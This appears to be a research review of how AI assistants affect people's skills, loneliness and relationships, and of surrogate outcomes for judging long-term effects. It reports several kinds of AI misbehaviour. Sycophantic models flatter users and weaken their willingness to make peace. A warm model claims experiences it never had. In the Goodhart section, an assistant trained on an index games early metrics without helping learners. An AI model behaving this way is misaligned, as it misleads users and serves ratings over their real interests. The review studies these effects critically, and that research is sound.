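| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but the assistant let weak participants reach that threshold, so more of them may have stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the assistant appeared. The gap in solving shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

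In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had started with similar scores. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the beginning.

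These experiments are probably better evidence about effort than about skill, since few adults would forget how to multiply fractions within fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone starts to feel slow when answers arrive in seconds, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Participants may also have resented losing a useful tool halfway through a task that paid the same however many problems they solved. The control group in the later experiments also lost a sidebar, but it held only old solutions or general tips. If annoyance explains the result, the effect could wear off within an hour. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know how long the effect lasts.

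### Learning a new tool at work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people with more reason to learn. They gave 52 programmers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years, two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

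The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for such a short session. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

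Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they encountered more errors. The typical programmer without the assistant encountered three, compared with one in the group that had it. Programmers could fix some of these errors only by understanding how Trio works. The gap in quiz scores was also largest on questions about debugging, the skill programmers need to check AI-written code.

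The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

- Four programmers had it write everything. They finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%.
- Four kept asking it to check or fix their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%.
- Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%.
- Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%.

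The remaining groups followed the same pattern: those who came to rely on the assistant scored low, and those who asked for explanations scored higher. These groups are tiny, and better programmers may ask better questions. Still, the two programmers in the last group got their code from the assistant and learned a great deal, so people can learn from a finished answer if they then work to understand it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with newer coding agents, which need less input from the user, but they didn't test any.

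The researchers had trouble running the experiment because, in their first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The German learner with an essay due, working at eleven at night, has nobody checking whether she uses it.

### Experts who stop practising

Students and new users of a library may fail to build a skill, while experts can lose one they already have. In the earlier model of skill as a stock, learners miss the daily gain from practice, and experts no longer practise enough to offset what they forget.

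The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while AI is helping them, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced the technology and the three months after.

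Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the drop. Doctors may also have had different kinds of patients in the examinations they did without AI, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The Decoder reports that 19 highly experienced doctors carried out all the examinations. Such doctors seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have grown used to the software pointing things out and started to look less carefully,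 in which case regular sessions without it might restore the habit of looking closely.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed an AI system for planning radiotherapy through its first year at a hospital group with five sites. The software proposes a radiation dose plan, which clinicians review and adjust. Planning became 15% faster and clinicians reported more confidence, but after a few months some became uneasy. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

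Denton and colleagues base their claim that AI can erode professional expertise on this study of 42 people, including doctors, physicists, planners and administrators. The researchers used interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. These methods can show how people's habits changed and what worried them, but they can't measure how much worse specialists have become at planning a treatment alone. The researchers also changed the system during the year, adding a display of who had altered a plan and why after clinicians asked for help in judging when to rely on the system.

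### Help that improved learning

In the autumn of 2023, Harvard physics lecturers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller gave 194 of their students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor the lecturers had built. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor and felt more engaged, KQED reports. They also finished in a median of 49 minutes, compared with 75 in class, according to the blog Learnframe. Harvard students are probably better than most at studying alone, so the result may not apply to other students.

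This is consistent with the Turkish experiment, because the AI at Harvard replaced a lesson, while GPT Base in Turkey replaced the practice that followed a teacher's lesson. An assistant can explain a topic better than a crowded classroom allows and still harm students' learning if it then solves the exercises for them.

Other studies found gains when the AI supplied explanations or hints. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics problems. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI asks about strategy and may not replace the students' answers with its own. The researchers concluded that under these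 rules AI can help students manage their own learning.

The gains don't always extend to every part of a subject. In *Impact of Generative AI-assisted programming on the computational thinking*, a study of high-school students, those who programmed with AI improved more than the control group at designing algorithms. Only the control group improved significantly at recognising patterns and evaluating solutions, although the difference between the groups on these skills could have been due to chance.

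How the help is designed seems to matter more than whether it comes from an AI. People learned most when they still had to work something out and when the assistant was reliable on the material.

The German learner would still have to choose an assistant of that kind over one that writes her essay. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another staff member kept students from opening other websites, so nobody with GPT Tutor could switch to ordinary ChatGPT. At home, they could have switched in seconds. Liu and colleagues similarly call tutoring modes and limits on use "band-aids", because the temptation to hand over the work remains.

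### Minutes and months

| Study | While people had the help | Afterwards | Time of the later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower | Same 90-minute session |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring version | Practice scores 127% higher | No significant difference | Same 90-minute session |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71% solved alone, against 77% | Immediately |
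| Shen and Tamkin | No significant time saving | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% | Straight after the tasks |
| Budzyń and colleagues | More adenomas found, in other trials | Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Over three months |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Planning 15% faster | Clinicians reported duller judgement | Over a year |
| Kestin and Miller | Median of 49 minutes, against 75 in class | More than twice as much learned | After the lessons |

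Randomised trials of working with or without an assistant are the best evidence of cause and effect, but they mostly tested people within minutes. The two workplace studies covered months, but neither had a comparison group. Even the Turkish experiment, spread over a term, tested students only on what they had practised in the same session. Liu and colleagues do cite one randomised trial, by André Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses.

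*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference in effect between short and long periods of AI use. That doesn't show how long the effects last, because a student can use an assistant for a whole term and take the test soon after the last session.

The gap could be wider on a later test. Work on desirable difficulties suggests that the benefits of effortful practice often appear only after a delay, and the people without AI in the Turkish and Trio experiments were already ahead of those with the plain assistants after a few minutes. But the gap could also close. Liu and colleagues' participants may have been as patient as usual the next morning, and a programmer who uses Trio every day will probably learn it however she started. Delegating one essay won't do the German learner much harm, but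 these trials don't measure the effect of delegating twenty-six.

### Did people know how much they had learned?

The students in Turkey misjudged how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't. The researchers asked them at the end of each session, after the exam, so taking it hadn't corrected their impression. High-achieving students were overconfident too, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine.

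The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study judged their own learning more accurately. Those who had used the assistant rated their learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, so a developer who asked only about enjoyment would have missed the difference in learning. At Harvard, engagement and learning both rose. In the radiotherapy study, confidence rose first and doubts came months later.

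Users' ratings therefore matched what they learned in some studies but not in others, so a developer who had only the ratings could not tell whether they reflected learning. A short test without the assistant would be more informative, even if it couldn't show what users would remember in six months.

### When the lost skill matters

People have always let some skills go when a tool could replace them. Most drivers can't shoe a horse, for example, and don't regret it. If an assistant is always available and always right, scoring lower without it may not matter much. Bastani and colleagues worried that people who lean on AI would be unable to catch its mistakes. This was a pressing concern when GPT-4 got half the school's problems wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, so the concern is weaker for school mathematics than it was in 2023. It remains strong for radiotherapy,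 because a clinician who approves a bad plan cannot undo the dose.

Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but point out that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. And sometimes the skill itself is what the person wants, as with the woman in the evening class.

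## Do AI advice and companionship leave people better off over time?

To find out whether AI advice and companionship do people good, researchers follow them for days or weeks and ask how lonely they feel, how often they see others and how satisfied they are with their lives. Testing people without the assistant can show whether they have learned a skill, but it wouldn't show whether a woman benefited from advice on whether to ring her sister after a quarrel. The conclusions researchers can draw also depend on the comparison group. A trial that compares two chatbots can show which is better for people, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

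### With AI and without it

The largest trial with a comparison group that carried on as usual took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that more than 12,000 people took part. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, describes a representative sample of the French population.

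The people who talked to an AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also had more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov says the conversations could feel good and still leave people lonelier.

The control group had no daily task, so the harm may have come partly from thinking about personal matters every day, and keeping a diary might have had the same effect. The increase in dinners eaten alone is harder to explain that way. Participants also started these conversations because researchers asked them to, and people who seek them out may respond differently.

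In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked the main services. Few participants used ChatGPT as a companion. 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

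Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for fourteen days than in the one-day group. This effect is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely about 53 times in 100. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the difference between the groups grew over the fortnight. Mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

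Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. Without her assistant, the German learner might ring a classmate about word order, and they might go on to talk about something else. But only about 8% of the answers described this kind of substitution, while 42% described little or no change in social life.

Among the 442 people who answered a further survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group now also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though they had not at the end of the fourteen days. They said they were using AI less than the control group, but the records some of them shared showed no significant difference. It is therefore unclear why the effect on loneliness lasted.

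The participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better as a result. Those who gave it up for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for a single day. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although correcting for this gave similar results. Everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably missed the people who would find it hardest.

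### Relief after a conversation

Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely afterwards than a control group. Participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. But the relief from each session generally shrank as the week went on, and loneliness also declined in the control group.

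Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* describes another experiment in the series, in which a warm chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and an unhelpful one had none. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after short conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics than after writing about the same topics in a journal. Both groups were reflecting on their own lives, so reflection alone can't explain the difference.

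An experiment with first-year students suggests that feeling better every evening doesn't necessarily make people less lonely in general. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 students to spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a short journal entry. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an account from the University of British Columbia's psychology department.

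The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. Li suggests that people need to give care as well as receive it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) makes a similar argument about the sacrifices in close relationships, such as collecting someone from the airport when you hate driving. The human partners may also have done better partly because a new student can meet a fellow student for lunch as well as talk to them.

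Purpose-built tools may do better than general chatbots. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being programme at several universities, found that students in the programme became more resilient and kept up some positive feelings better than the control group. They also felt less lonely and had a stronger sense of belonging, but only by about 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations. Many other trials have tested chatbots designed to treat depression or anxiety, but researchers have not agreed on how well these work in the long term.

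### Four weeks with a warmer assistant

The most detailed evidence on how people's feelings about a chatbot change comes from a trial with 2,028 British adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences it had never had and behaved like a friend.

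In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. Ratings from a first conversation, which is roughly what developers collect for RLHF, would have exaggerated the appeal of warmth. But the warmer versions were still rated more engaging after a month, so a developer who waited for later ratings would probably still have chosen them.

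Attachment grew while enjoyment declined. People who had the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended (by about 6 points out of 100) and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Sadness rose over the month in all groups, and more steeply with the warm versions, though mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, where people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

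About 23% of participants became sadder about parting with the model while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings vary from day to day, so comparing versions of the model is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, one more showed it than if they had discussed politics with a cold version.

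After four weeks, people with the warm versions were no better or worse off in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others) than people with the cold ones. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The trial can't show whether four weeks with any of these models was better than going without one.

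People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That might support the idea that daily reflection on personal matters caused some of the harm in France. However, a separate group who talked to the model only once did about as well as those who discussed emotional matters for a month, so the emotional conversations may have not helped, rather than done harm. This comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the separate group at random.

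Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive ChatGPT's voice was, and whether the topics were personal. An early version of the paper reported small advantages for voice, but a later version reported no significant effects of any of these differences.

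Across the whole sample, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. The study had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so either change could have come from the season or a holiday. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

### Advice that people follow

People may turn to an assistant for help with a problem rather than for company. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems.

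By the follow-up, their well-being was about the same as that of people who had talked about their hobbies, and both groups had returned to roughly where they started. Immediately after the conversation, it had been slightly lower than the hobby group's, perhaps because hobbies are more pleasant to talk about than personal problems.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, and they said it had made them feel better. But people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is about. A company that surveyed only users who followed its advice might therefore conclude that the advice worked even if it hadn't.

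A single conversation with a friend might not change anyone's general well-being three weeks later either. Good advice could also help with a sore knee without affecting a score that combines mood, anxiety and life satisfaction. The trial provides some reassurance about harm, since depression and anxiety worsened about equally often in both groups, and fewer than 1% of participants would have received a potentially harmful reply if the researchers hadn't filtered them.

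### Agreement and quarrels

If a sycophantic assistant tells the woman who has quarrelled with her sister that she was right, she may see less reason to ring. Cheng and colleagues tested this effect in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. Their study comes closer to measuring an effect on character than most research on chatbots. People who read a sycophantic reply to a hypothetical conflict were 28% less willing to take steps to repair it than people who read a non-sycophantic one. In live conversations the difference was 10%. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

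The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why people became less willing to make peace. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise. Being less willing to repair a conflict isn't always a fault. Someone whose sister has been borrowing money and lying about it for years may be right not to ring her.

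Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied the effects of repeated exposure to sycophantic AI. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

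People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, and felt better after talking to it, than people who used the neutral version. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, by a fifth of a standard deviation, although they spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an assistant that understands people without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem.

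Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. In another experiment, one conversation with the sycophantic model didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider her point of view less. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the difference may come from what each team compared. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with a neutral one that took no side. If the non-sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments encouraged people to think about the other person, that encouragement, rather than flattery, may explain part of the gap they found in willingness to make peace.

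Many people want an AI that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Their main reasons were that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

### The people who turn to chatbots

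In observational studies, people who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier, but this would be true even if chatbots had no effect, provided lonely people were more likely to use them. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people use an AI companion, compared with 10% of the others. The town then has 190 users, of whom 120 are lonely. That is 63% of users, compared with 22% of non-users, even though using a companion has made nobody lonelier.

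Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't establish that chatbot use made them lonelier. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led her to start talking to ChatGPT for half an hour a night.

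Following people for longer can show which change tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other, but an event such as a breakup, which might increase both, can still affect the results.

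### How people felt at the time and later

Several of these experiments measured both how people felt about the conversations and how they were doing later.

| Study | Comparison | At the time | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold model | Warm model more engaging, and mood better afterwards | No difference in emotional or social health after four weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral model | People felt better and more understood | Satisfaction with social contact 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 |
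| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat | Well-being slightly lower after advice | No difference after two to three weeks |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily AI conversations or life as usual | Conversations could feel good | More loneliness and lower life satisfaction after 28 days |

In two of these trials, a good experience came before a worse outcome. In the trial of warm and cold models, the early advantage led to no later benefit. In the advice trial, the immediate measure made personal advice look worse than it turned out to be. Momentary ratings were therefore a poor guide to later well-being, but it doesn't follow that whatever feels good in a chatbot is harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues classed satisfaction with social contact as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating.

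None of these four trials followed people for much more than a month. Folk and Dunn's year-long study covers a more useful period but did not randomly assign participants. Friendships usually fade over years, and Ruan and colleagues warn that someone might see less of other people without feeling lonely at first, yet gradually become worse at getting on with them. Researchers who asked about loneliness would not detect this until it was well advanced.

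Character is even harder to measure, and researchers have mostly relied on what people say about themselves. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people were willing to make peace, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked about humility. People who have just been told they are in the right may not be good judges of either. Researchers would learn more by checking whether participants contacted the person they had fallen out with, and by asking that person a year later how the two were getting on.

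## Can early measurements stand in for long-term outcomes?

Developers cannot wait a year for results every time they change an assistant. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. They report that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. Developers therefore need something they can measure this month that predicts how people will be doing next year. Medical researchers have long had the same need and call such a measurement a surrogate outcome. A cancer trial, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

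### Extra heartbeats

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats would prevent such deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, the trial enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already worked on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, before the comparison began.

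Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on a placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early. In their final analysis, they still didn't know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

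According to the review, doctors later extended the result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. A surrogate that fails for one treatment and one group of patients may still work for others.

### Prentice's criterion

The trial's first results appeared in 1989. In the same year Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for calling something a surrogate. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must tell nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, where the bar means "given",

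P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If extra heartbeats were a valid surrogate for death, two patients with the same history of them would face the same risk of death whether or not they were taking the drugs. A surrogate must also predict the outcome, because otherwise a treatment could change the surrogate a great deal without changing the outcome. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs evidently also affected the risk of death in some other way.

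Whether a measurement meets this condition depends on which treatments a trial compares. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease in a trial comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a measurement that works for comparing two German tutors may be useless for comparing a tutor with a companion.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify. To check them, researchers need the late outcome for both the treated and the untreated group, so they have to run the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. They save time only on later trials of similar treatments.

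### How a good sign can point the wrong way

Suppose a company adds hints to an app for practising German, and accuracy in practice rises by 2 points. In the company's records, each extra point of accuracy goes with 1 more point on a later exam, so the company expects exam scores to rise by 2. But the hints also do some of the thinking for the learners, which directly costs them 3 exam points. The net effect is

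2 × 1 − 3 = −1

The hints raise practice accuracy, and learners who are more accurate in practice tend to score higher on the exam, yet the hints lower exam scores. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Practice accuracy fails Prentice's criterion here because, among learners who were equally accurate in practice, those with hints score 3 points lower on the exam. The Turkish students who practised with plain GPT-4 also did better in practice but worse on the exam.

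A hidden common cause can also mislead the company. Suppose keen learners do better both in practice and on the exam, so that accuracy itself accounts for only 0.2 of the 1 exam point associated with each point of accuracy. Hints that raise accuracy by 2 points would then add only 0.4 exam points, and if they also directly lowered exam scores by half a point, the result would be a net loss. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that platforms face this problem when they use users' current activity to predict whether they will stay. A change could increase activity and still drive users away.

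### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures all of a treatment's effects. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several, using one dataset that lacks the long-term outcome and another that doesn't record who received the treatment.

| Data | Which treatment people had | Early measurements | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | Known | Known | Not yet known |
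| Historical records | Not known | Known | Known |

The method has three steps:

1. In the historical records, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from people's background. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average index between the groups in the experiment. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

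Suppose past learners took an unaided writing test after two weeks and another after six months. In their records, each point on the early test goes with 0.5 points on the late one, and each weekly hour of voluntary practice goes with 3 points. A new version of the assistant raises the early test score by 4 points but reduces practice by half an hour a week. Its predicted effect at six months is

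0.5 × 4 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5

A developer who looked only at the early test would have expected a gain of 2.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, no unmeasured factor affects both which treatment people get and their outcomes. Random assignment guarantees this. Second, the early measurements together meet Prentice's criterion. Third, the relation between early measurements and late outcomes is the same in the historical records as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

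Using more measurements makes Prentice's criterion more plausible. If schooling raises wages through mathematics, language and social skills, a mathematics test alone misses two of the routes. But Athey and colleagues prove that the two sets of data cannot be used to test whether all three assumptions hold. The developer has to argue for them on other grounds or wait for the late outcomes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one of several attempts to adapt the method to cases with hidden common causes.

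### Tests of the index

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California for which they had nine years of results from four places. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and the records of who had received training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then used the remaining data from those three places to predict the long-term effect in Riverside. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the true effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was also 35% smaller than with the real long-term data, an improvement that would normally require more than twice as many participants.

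This was a favourable case because the programme was the same in all four places and because having a job in the first eighteen months is an early instance of the outcome itself. Predicting friendship or character from a questionnaire requires a much larger inference.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a second test, on a company's decisions about which customers to target. The effects estimated from the index after one month were indistinguishable from those the researchers later calculated from 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. However, Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison between decisions based on the index and those based on the true outcome had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

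### What platforms have found

The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that effects rarely change from good to bad over time. They thought published research exaggerates the surrogate paradox because reversals make better stories. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a two-month average can include the first two weeks. Two months is also short compared with the time it takes to learn a language such as German. Still, the result suggests that the surrogate paradox is an exception.

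The listed exceptions include changes to content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some of the rules that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube pushed down videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than the comparison group.

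The choice between writing the learner's essay and making her draft it looks more like these exceptions than like a typical Netflix experiment, because having it written is more appealing at first but drafting it may be better for her. Platforms also have an advantage over her developer because their long-term goal is usually continued use. They can measure use early, and the experts found that it often predicted later use as well as any elaborate index did, whereas an outcome such as a lasting friendship has no early instance to measure.

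The experts trusted surrogates from past experiments more than surrogates from ordinary records. In ordinary records, heavy use of a service now may predict heavy use later because some people have a lot of free time. A feature that increases use now doesn't give anyone more free time, so it may not increase later use. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often misjudged the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. An index can look very precise even when it is wrong, because its margin of error doesn't account for mistaken assumptions.

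A biased index can still lead to good decisions if it usually favours the version with better long-term outcomes. Two organisations told the workshop that theirs did. But both were using the index to judge changes, and an index is more likely to mislead when a system is trained to raise it.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical relation tends to break down once people use it to control something. This can happen to a surrogate index because its weights describe how early measurements and late outcomes were related when nobody was trying to raise the index. A system built to raise it can find new ways to raise the early measurements, and these may not improve the late outcomes.

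In the German example, an extra hour of practice a week adds 3 points to the index. Past learners who practised for an extra hour had mostly spent it working, which is presumably why they wrote better later. An assistant trained on the index could add an hour more easily with constant reminders and exercises so easy that the learner keeps tapping. The index would rise by 3 points, but her German might not improve at all. Comparability would then fail, because an hour of practice would no longer have the same relationship to later writing as it did in the historical records.

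Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, many people who clicked went on to buy, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product. An expert at the workshop described a similar problem for platforms. A company finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications increase activity on day 7 but remove the reason it predicted activity on day 60.

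An index can also overstate long-term benefits even when nobody has exploited it. Suppose a company tests many versions of its assistant, and half of the variation in their index scores comes from prediction errors unrelated to the true effects. On average, about half of the winning version's lead will be due to error. Training worsens both exploitation and this overstatement, because it tries an enormous number of small changes and keeps those that raise the score.

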